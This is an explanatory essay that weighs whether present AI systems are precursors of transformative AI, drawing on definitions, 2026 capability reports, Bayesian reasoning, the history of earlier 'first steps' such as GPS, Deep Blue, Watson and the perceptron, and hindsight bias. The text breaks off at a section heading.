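# How to judge whether today's AI is a precursor of transformative AI

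## What it means to call today's AI a precursor of transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No AI system has done that yet, but many researchers, executives and journalists describe present systems, chiefly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as early forms of TAI. Critics reply that these descriptions assume that present systems will lead to TAI. This disputed idea, that a present system is an early stage of a development that leads to TAI, is a precursor claim.

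People who argue about whether today's AI is a precursor of transformative AI often disagree about definitions before they discuss any facts. They may have different transformations in mind, or different ideas of what something must do to count as a precursor.

### How large a change

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He defined TAI as AI that brings about a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version, under which any one of these is enough:

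- AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Some technology that is itself AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

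The conditions on science and jobs concern what AI could do, so a system might meet them in a laboratory before it changed anyone's life. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thinks anything that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much milder change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They shifted much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

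Lesser changes matter too, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) distinguishes three levels of transformative AI. All three require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. "Narrowly transformative" AI causes such change mainly in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in war. "Transformative" AI causes it in most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a general rise in productivity is a key sign of it. "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to the radical level, and from here on "TAI" refers only to that level.

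So someone who calls AI transformative may mean that it resembles electricity, which may be true but is not a claim about TAI. AI also doesn't have to progress from one level of transformation to the next. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that nuclear weapons transformed war but did not directly lead to anything broader, whereas steam power helped to start the industrial revolution. They also allow that a radical change could arrive without a smaller one before it as a warning.

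TAI is defined by its effect on the world, unlike artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by its ability to match humans across most cognitive tasks. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technological progress several times over could be transformative even if it failed at much that an ordinary adult can do. Definitions of AGI vary, and some are scorecards, but public statements about AGI often include no definition. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said "I do think we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a test or a threshold.

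### Capability, deployment and transformation

A second confusion concerns timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when people build that ability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the ability measurably affects productivity, jobs, security or the balance between states.

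Decades can separate these stages. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

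A system can therefore be a precursor on one count and not on another. A model might be well on the way to automating research while having little effect on the economy. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes one such path, on which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. On another of its paths, AI first speeds up growth and research across many sectors, and the self-improvement comes later. Little economic change would be expected on the first path but would be evidence against the second. Popularity is also ambiguous, because a chatbot could change how a billion people look things up and still contribute nothing towards a machine that does science unaided.

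### What AI can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

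Models also work as agents, carrying out many steps on a computer by themselves to reach a goal. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models are improving rapidly at the skills AI research requires, and are getting harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues note that in December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Gains have since continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from step to step.

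AI models do worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer mechanically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, another leading developer.

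METR found that AI capabilities inside Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

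### Three things "precursor" can mean

Sometimes "precursor" means only that one thing resembles another, as a warm day in February resembles spring without helping to bring it about. Claims of this kind are based on how many features today's models share with a description of TAI or AGI.

A precursor can also be a part that the later technology needs. Spectacle-makers ground lenses for about three centuries before anyone put two of them in a tube to make a telescope. Telescopes needed lenses, but the spectacle trade was not developing toward telescopes. TAI might likewise need language models, along with some other invention that nobody has made yet. Anyone who claims this should explain why TAI needs language models and what else is missing.

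In the strict sense, a precursor is an early stage of a process that is still running. For example, when a river rises at an upstream gauge, the same water reaches the town below some hours later, unless the rain stops or a dam holds it back. Calling something a precursor in this sense gives an investigator much more to work with, because they can ask what drives the process, how fast it moves and what could stop it.

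In practice, people often mix these senses. Brockman welcomed GPT-6 Astra by saying that people may someday date an "AGI era" from this moment. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a historical claim and compares Astra to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era even though it lacked most features of today's phones. The comparison is fair about features, but we call that phone the first because others followed it, and we don't yet know what will follow Astra.

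Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) makes a process claim that coding agents speed up research, research produces better models, and better models make better coding agents. The article calls this loop "now structurally visible". Its main evidence is a remark by the head of Anthropic's Claude Code that AI writes "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The remark is weak evidence that coding agents speed up research, and it doesn't support the rest of the loop, since a company can have AI write all its code and still wait on slow experiments or scarce chips. The METR estimate is more direct evidence about the loop because it concerns the pace of progress itself.

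### Signs and underlying factors

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky thinks that if TAI is some way off, it may not yet feel as though it is coming. He compares the situation to a pan of water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F (21°C to 66°C). Someone watching for bubbles will see no trend, while someone with a thermometer can see that the water is getting hotter and will boil if it reaches 212°F (100°C).

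His real-world example is COVID-19. In January 2020 there were few cases, fewer deaths and no general sense of emergency, but case counts were growing exponentially, and some people used them to predict full hospitals and closed schools. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures from greenhouse gas emissions instead of extending the recent trend. For AI, the quantities that might serve this purpose include the size and cost of models, which grow regularly enough to project.

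Karnofsky distrusts the obvious alternative, tracking how impressive AI systems are, because AI does not develop abilities in the order that people do. Computers beat the best humans at chess in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell cats from dogs in photographs. AI might match the minds of insects, then mice, then monkeys, in which case it would show hardly any sign of scientific ability until very late. Or it might master tasks that take a person one second, then tasks that take ten. Measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete now show something like this second pattern. Karnofsky's other reason is that experts disagree wildly about the same result, with one friend seeing proof that powerful AI is close and another seeing a minor advance.

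The disagreement has continued with newer systems. Earlier in 2026 Brockman put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. A percentage like Brockman's needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability, and *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has one. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but is not 50% better. Benchmarks can therefore rank models fairly well without showing how far apart they are, or how far any of them is from a goal.

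The thermometer analogy also has a weakness. People know where water boils because they have boiled it many times, but nobody has yet seen an AI become transformative. Karnofsky also starts from the belief that AI able to automate science and technology is in some sense inevitable if society and computing keep advancing, because brains are common and seem to need no rare materials. For someone who shares that belief, underlying trends help estimate when such AI will arrive, but they do much less to persuade someone who doubts that the present line of work leads there.

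### How an observation counts

An observation supports a precursor claim only so far as it is likelier if the path leads to TAI than if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact. Write H for the hypothesis that the present path leads to TAI and E for the observation:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / (P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H))

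Suppose someone initially gives H a 20% chance, and E has a 60% chance of occurring if H is true and a 30% chance if H is false. Out of 100 such cases, we would expect H to be true in 20, with E occurring in 12 of them, and false in 80, with E occurring in 24. E therefore occurs in 36 cases, and H is true in 12 of those, so seeing E raises the probability of H from 20% to 33%. If E were equally likely whether or not H was true, the probability would stay at 20%, however spectacular E was.

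The Riemann proof shows why it is hard to judge whether today's AI is a precursor of transformative AI. The proof was a surprise, since forecasters with strong track records had put the chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes Riemann, by the end of the year at 10%. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called it the result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI contrasts his view with the possibility that the skill needed may not carry far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding, so a model could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

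How strongly the proof supports H depends on the alternative. The proof is strong evidence against the hypothesis that AI progress was about to stall. It is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that AI becomes excellent wherever a computer can check the answer and stays mediocre elsewhere, because that hypothesis predicts the proof almost as well as H does. If the proof is only 1.2 times as likely on H as on this second hypothesis, it raises the probability of H from 20% to 23%. METR's finding about the useless evaluations is evidence against H. If it were half as likely on H as on the rival hypothesis, it alone would lower the probability from 20% to 11%. These ratios are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and most of the serious disagreement is about what they should be.

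Two independent observations, each twice as likely if H is true as if it is false, would raise the probability of H from 20% to 50%. The hundreds of mathematical results since September are far from independent, because they come from a few families of models trained in similar ways. Someone who has already taken account of the first dozen should change their estimate very little in response to the rest.

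## Evidence from history: earlier first steps and hindsight

People have announced first steps toward general AI since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to see what became of many of them. Their record helps in judging today's claims, but it is easy to misread. After an early success, people may assume that continuing with the same approach will reach the goal. They may also look back from an endpoint, real or expected, and see a path toward it in work that had other aims.

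### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that optimism about AI often depended on inferring that, because a program had done something a little like thinking, further work would lead to programs that really thought. He called this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's earliest critics, took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), quotes his description of AI researchers who believe they are "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" and so count any improvement as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.

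A monkey climbing a tree does get slightly closer to the moon, and a plot of its height would show steady improvement until it reached the top. Climbing can't cover the rest of the distance, but you couldn't tell that from the early part of the plot. Dreyfus later pointed out that calling something a first step assumes there will be a successful last one. He thought AI's limit was common sense, the everyday knowledge people use without noticing they have it.

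People still talk this way, if more cautiously. In December 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet called OpenAI's o3 model "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" but said it was not AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Eight months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5 "generally intelligent" but said it could not keep learning after its release, which he thought an AGI should do, according to The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025). Chollet was claiming that o3 was a precursor of AGI. The high score o3 had just earned on his benchmark supports that claim only if whatever produced the score would also produce the abilities o3 lacked.

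### What became of earlier first steps

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. A person gave it a starting state, a goal, a list of allowed operations and a table showing which operations reduced which kinds of difference. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it couldn't apply that operation yet, applying it became a smaller goal. This worked on logic exercises and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but people had to turn each problem into states and operations, which is the hard part of most real problems.

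Simon's expectations went well beyond puzzles. In 1960, as Mitchell recounts, he declared that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The name General Problem Solver (GPS) encouraged such expectations. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his phrase for naming code after the human ability its author hopes it has. He thought GPS should have had a duller name, such as "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Later programs for planning robots' actions built on GPS, but today's language models do not.

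Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was also called a first step in an AI revolution. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second on specially made chips and scored them with rules that engineers and chess masters had tuned by hand. The chips and rules were useless for anything except chess, and IBM retired the machine. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero also searched ahead, but it learned for itself which positions were good, and it beat the strongest conventional chess program. Searching ahead therefore remained useful after Deep Blue, but it was an old idea that Deep Blue's designers had not invented.

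IBM called its Watson system "a first step into cognitive systems". Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a large store of text for possible answers, scoring each with many separate programs and combining the scores using weights learned from old quiz questions. This method suited questions with short factual answers. One IBM executive said Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, but IBM's attempt to turn it into an adviser on cancer treatment disappointed doctors. The company sold off much of its health business in 2022. Some chatbots look up documents before they answer, as Watson did, but otherwise they took little from it.

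AlphaGo has a better claim to being a precursor. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure combined them. The program improved by playing against itself, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). *AGI Progress Report* groups DeepMind's web page about AlphaGo with IBM's promotion of Watson, as cases where people imagined more than the technology could do. That was a fair judgment about general intelligence, but DeepMind went on to use AlphaGo's approach for mathematical proofs, and AI companies now train language models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check. AlphaGo contributed to that line of work, although language models came from research on predicting text.

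Mitchell's other example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that an admirer called a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell presented this in 2021 as another instance of the fallacy, but this example has held up worst. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3's successors, and the leading models of 2026 still start from the same recipe, in which developers first train a very large neural network to predict text and then train it further for particular uses. GPT-3 plainly was a step toward much more general systems, whether or not these lead to TAI. Mitchell was still right that nobody could infer this from how impressive GPT-3 looked.

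### Predicted dates

Claims about first steps often come with dates, which are easier to collect. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 AI predictions that other researchers had gathered from publications since the 1950s. Of these, 95 included an estimate of when AI comparable to humans would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of the 95 a single median date and used the dates to test two popular jokes about AI forecasters.

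Forecasters most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which fits the joke that it is always that far away. The data did not support the other joke, that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just before they die. If people writing in 1965 and in 2005 tended to predict the same gap, their estimates were probably based very little on measured progress.

The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction,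 and Armstrong sorted the same predictions again by the forecaster's field:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, so the exact percentages mean little. But people who worked on AGI were roughly twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. That could be because they knew more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more inclined to work on it.

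Published predictions also come from people who wanted to publish one. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made well-known public predictions by 1980, and most of his respondents did not expect human-level AI before 2014. The field as a whole was therefore less optimistic than its famous quotations suggest, because those came from its most confident members.

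### Where the argument stops

The history of neural networks is the best reason not to rely too heavily on the first-step fallacy as an objection. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

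A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. With two inputs, this amounts to drawing a straight line across a graph and answering yes on one side of it. A perceptron therefore can't learn to answer yes when exactly one of the two inputs is on, because the yes cases sit at two opposite corners of a square, the no cases sit at the other two, and no straight line can separate them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved limits of this kind. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s after harsh official reviews in Britain and the United States.

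Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but they were hard to train. Mitchell writes that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples and couldn't scale up to complex problems. This changed around 2010, thanks to huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Almost seventy years after the Navy's announcement, machines built on neural networks can walk, talk, see and write. Someone who invoked the first-step fallacy in 1975 to dismiss the perceptron as a dead end would have been wrong, even though its early success proved nothing.

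Sceptics have also made bad predictions. Dreyfus belittled chess programs in the 1960s and then lost to one in 1967. Armstrong and Sotala begin their classification of predictions with a Boeing engineer's claim that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than a ten-person airliner. Mitchell thought in 2021 that AI's cycle of booms and collapses would probably continue, but by December 2026 the boom had only grown. The optimistic forecasts she quoted included Shane Legg's 2008 prediction that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether Legg was right depends on the definition of human level, but his forecast no longer looks far-fetched.

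*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) assesses five predictions, including Dreyfus's criticism and the plans of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Treating the criticism as a prediction is right, because a claim that a line of research will stall needs as much support as a claim that it will succeed.

Language models may also be unlike the earlier systems. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that the perceptron, AlphaGo and other landmark systems each had one purpose, whereas language models turned out to be useful for a vast range of things that nobody had trained them for. If Sloan is right, failed extrapolations from chess or quiz shows are weaker evidence about extrapolations from language models, because much of the old error lay in assuming that a narrow system would become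 broad. Deep Blue and Watson would then deserve less weight as warnings. They would still deserve some weight, because language models may not be broad enough to do everything TAI requires.

### Precursors in the history of science

Historians have argued for almost a century about the opposite mistake, which this report calls hindsight reading. In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who studied the past for the sake of the present. They sorted historical figures into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, and told the story so that it led naturally to the institutions of their own day. Butterfield objected that this leaves out most of what happened, including what the people involved were trying to do.

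The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem made a similar complaint about the idea of a precursor in the history of science. Silveira (2024), in *Georges Canguilhem y la Epistemología Histórica*, explains what Canguilhem called the "virus of the precursor". A precursor is supposed to be someone who went part of the way along a road that somebody else later finished. This places the person in both their own period and the one they supposedly anticipated. Canguilhem thought historians could do this only by lifting an idea out of the setting that gave it meaning, and he regarded their pleasure in finding precursors as a clear sign of incompetence.

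Canguilhem's example is Aristarchus of Samos, a Greek astronomer who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun some eighteen centuries before Copernicus did. Books often present Aristarchus as a forerunner who lacked only the mathematics. Canguilhem replied that a historian should make sure two stretches of road belong to the same road before laying them end to end. Copernicus wanted a single rational system of the heavens and faulted earlier astronomers for not having one, so on Canguilhem's view he was working on a different problem from Aristarchus.

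Historians can still use their knowledge of how things turned out. Chimisso (2003), in *The tribunal of philosophy and its norms*, shows that Canguilhem openly judged past doctrines by present knowledge. In this he followed Gaston Bachelard, who called the history of science "essentially a judged history". In the case of AI, we can fairly use what we now know to explain why a perceptron couldn't learn certain rules, but it would be a mistake to say that Rosenblatt was working toward ChatGPT.

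Canguilhem's objection is strongest when only a resemblance connects two things. Aristarchus and Copernicus both put the Sun in the middle, but Canguilhem thought they shared little else. The perceptron and modern neural networks are also connected by a descent that historians can trace, because generations of researchers kept the basic idea of learning by adjusting weights and passed it on through their papers and students. Anyone who calls a present system a precursor of TAI is claiming a descent that hasn't happened yet, and can so far point only to the resemblance and to reasons for expecting the descent to follow.

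### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight in experiments published in 1975. In one, students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. One group estimated how likely each ending was without being told the result. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different ending had occurred, then asked them to estimate from the facts in the passage how likely each ending had been.

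Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory the figures were about 21% and 38%. The effect appeared even though most of the groups had heard a false ending. Believing an ending also changed which facts in the passage the students considered important. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still rated it more likely than uninformed people did.

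The success of neural networks also looks more predictable in hindsight than it was. Methods that learned from data eventually beat methods that relied on hand-written rules. But when Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her not to put "artificial intelligence" on job applications, and neural networks were among the approaches that had disappointed. Most of the evidence that now makes their success look natural didn't exist yet. Anyone who uses this history to argue that today's dominant method will lead to transformative AI should ask how confident they would have been in 1990.

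Fischhoff's students believed they had been told a fact, whereas people who expect TAI have only an expectation. A strong expectation seems likely to distort judgement in the same way, though his results don't prove it. Someone sure that TAI will arrive in 2030 will probably see the events of 2026 as more significant, and as leading more directly to TAI, than someone with no view.

### Looking back from the future

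Some precursor claims appeal to what people will think later. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predicted that people would come to recognise the best models of the day as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now recognise ENIAC, the 1945 machine, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Marcus, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting".

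ENIAC was slow, filled a large room and needed people to set up each new calculation with cables and switches, but it could do many kinds of calculation. The comparison is right to suggest that the faults of the 2023 models likewise don't show that they lacked generality. But people could already judge ENIAC's generality in 1945, because they could compare it with the machine Alan Turing had described in 1936, which could carry out any calculation that a person can spell out as a procedure. There is no comparable standard for general intelligence.

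ENIAC's claim to be the first computer is also less secure than the comparison suggests. Britain's Colossus machines, which helped to break German codes, were running in 1944, but the government kept them secret for decades. In 1973 an American court ruled that ENIAC's inventors had taken basic ideas from an earlier machine by the physicist John Atanasoff. Historians still call ENIAC first because they specify a general-purpose electronic computer, which excludes its rivals. Even where people agree on a first, they choose the criteria afterwards. Later computers also mostly followed a different design, which stored programs in memory. ENIAC's team worked out that design with others while still building ENIAC.

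Greg Brockman made similar remarks about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he told reporters that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, the answer would be "about this time" and perhaps this model. He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

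OpenAI was more reserved. Its launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When a reporter asked whether the company was declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this reply as a sign that the term is now used as marketing. Days earlier, Altman had dismissed AGI as a poorly defined term.

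For Brockman to be right, people must come to agree that some system is AGI, see Astra as part of the same development, and date its beginning from Astra and not from, say, ChatGPT in 2022 or some model of 2028. Nobody can check this yet. His "couple of years" sets a rough date, but a poll in 2028 would show what people had come to believe, which depends partly on how often companies had told them so. Bauschard, who is fairly sympathetic, concedes that a claim about the start of an era is harder to falsify than other claims about AGI.

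Brockman's way of talking has some merit, though. Large changes often have no sharp beginning, and people living through them can't tell which event will matter. If AGI arrives gradually, any date is partly a convention, and "about now" may be as accurate as anyone can be. Sloan thinks the exact moment of arrival is already unknowable. An insider who has watched several generations of models may also notice a change in kind before outsiders can measure it.

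Brockman had made a more useful claim a few months earlier. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview with Kantrowitz, he said that the debate about how far text models could go was over, and that they were "going to go to AGI". This is bolder than his September remark, which adds only a starting date, but it could noticeably turn out to be wrong, for example if text models stopped improving or if AGI needed a quite different design. Some people argue instead that AGI already exists by any reasonable standard, as in a *Nature* commentary covered in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Their case depends on definitions rather than hindsight.

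### Beliefs about history behind the forecasts

Forecasters can agree on the facts about present AI and still disagree about the future, because they have different views of how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that this explains much of the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, each side has to take a position, often without saying so, on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation speeds up, holds steady or slows down over the long run.

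Fisher and Severini describe the pace of innovation as a contest between bottlenecks and new ideas. If bottlenecks multiply faster than people can overcome them, progress stagnates. If people overcome them as fast as they appear, progress is steady. If new ideas make further ideas easier to find, progress accelerates without any obvious limit, which is the pattern behind talk of a "singularity". Fisher and Severini think that past data can't settle which of these will happen, because people first have to decide how closely the future will resemble the past.

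Their most striking example is Henry Adams, an American historian. In 1904 Adams noted that the world's coal output had been doubling about every ten years. He took this as a measure of human power in general and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to thought. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

World coal output kept growing, but far more slowly. Doubling every ten years from 1900 to 2020 would have multiplied it by 2¹², or 4,096, but it rose roughly tenfold. Adams had good data for several decades but no explanation of why the doubling should continue, so he couldn't have known when it would stop. AI progress did become very fast around 2025, but crediting Adams with foresight for that would be hindsight, since coal had nothing to do with it. Fisher and Severini call Adams a forerunner of modern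 believers in the singularity, a label Canguilhem would have disliked.

Sceptics can make the same mistake with a different curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. Modis had said his estimate was only notional, but the case shows that choosing an S-curve also means making an uncertain assumption about the course of history.

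Fisher and Severini also worry that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and if it does arrive, that race will be much of the reason. Someone judging a precursor claim should therefore remember that the people who make such claims also decide how much to invest. When many people expect TAI, it becomes somewhat more likely, whether or not their original reasons were good.

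But they go too far in treating the answers to their questions as beyond proof. Nobody can show from data that progress will accelerate for a century, but over two or three years researchers can measure whether AI systems are improving faster than before and whether AI is contributing to the speedup. Beliefs about history matter most for long extrapolations, so a forecast of TAI by 2030 depends on them less than Adams's forecast did.

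### Guarding against both mistakes

It helps to count the supposed precursors that failed. Of the systems described above, the leading models of 2026 owe a great deal to the perceptron and GPT-3, something to AlphaGo, and little or nothing to GPS, Deep Blue and Watson. This sample is biased towards successes, because systems that later work built on are more likely to become famous. A fairer list would include whatever people called first steps at the time, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which copied specialists' knowledge into rules and broke down in unfamiliar situations, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which promised advanced AI and ran into similar trouble. The count also shows only whether later AI built on a system, not whether the system was a precursor of TAI, which doesn't exist yet.

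Another precaution is to fix the criteria beforehand. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. We can tell that they were off by 29 years because they named an event and a date. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting a testable statement from any prediction that lacks one and making its hidden assumptions explicit, without making the claim stronger or weaker than its author meant. One could start from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests automating multi-step workflows. Someone who thinks that Astra began the AGI era could say now what scores they expect its successors to reach by 2028 or, better, what share of real jobs they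 expect them to do.

The most useful precaution is to ask what mechanism is supposed to link one stage to the next. That question would have exposed the weakness of the claims about Watson in 2011. Watson had learned to weigh evidence by training on thousands of old quiz questions with known, short answers. Cancer treatment offers few such questions, so there was no good reason to expect the same method to work there. GPT-3's supporters had a better answer in 2020. OpenAI researchers had already found that prediction errors fell smoothly as models grew and were trained on more text with more compute, which gave a reason to expect further scaling to help. Their measurements didn't show how far the improvement would go or which abilities would come with it. For Astra and its rivals, the proposed mechanisms are growth in compute, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research, and researchers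 can measure each of them while it is happening.

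## Checklists: does today's AI have the traits of transformative AI?

In most public arguments about how close AI is to AGI, someone lists the abilities a general intelligence should have, checks which of them today's models have, and concludes that AGI is near or far, without mentioning a mechanism. Such a list is better than a vague impression because it is easy to understand and other people can check it.

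Judging AI by the share of traits it already has is like telling a customer that a house is 60% finished. Builders can safely say this because their plan lists every part, the parts together make a house, and the people who put up the walls also know how to put on a roof. For AI, these are all assumptions. The list may leave out something essential, strength in one trait may not make up for weakness in another, and the methods that gave a model its present abilities may not give it the missing ones. If they can't, counting the present abilities as progress toward transformative AI is an example of the first-step fallacy.

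Almost all published lists describe AGI rather than transformative AI. An AI could meet every item on such a list and still change little because it cost too much to run.

### Sparks of AGI

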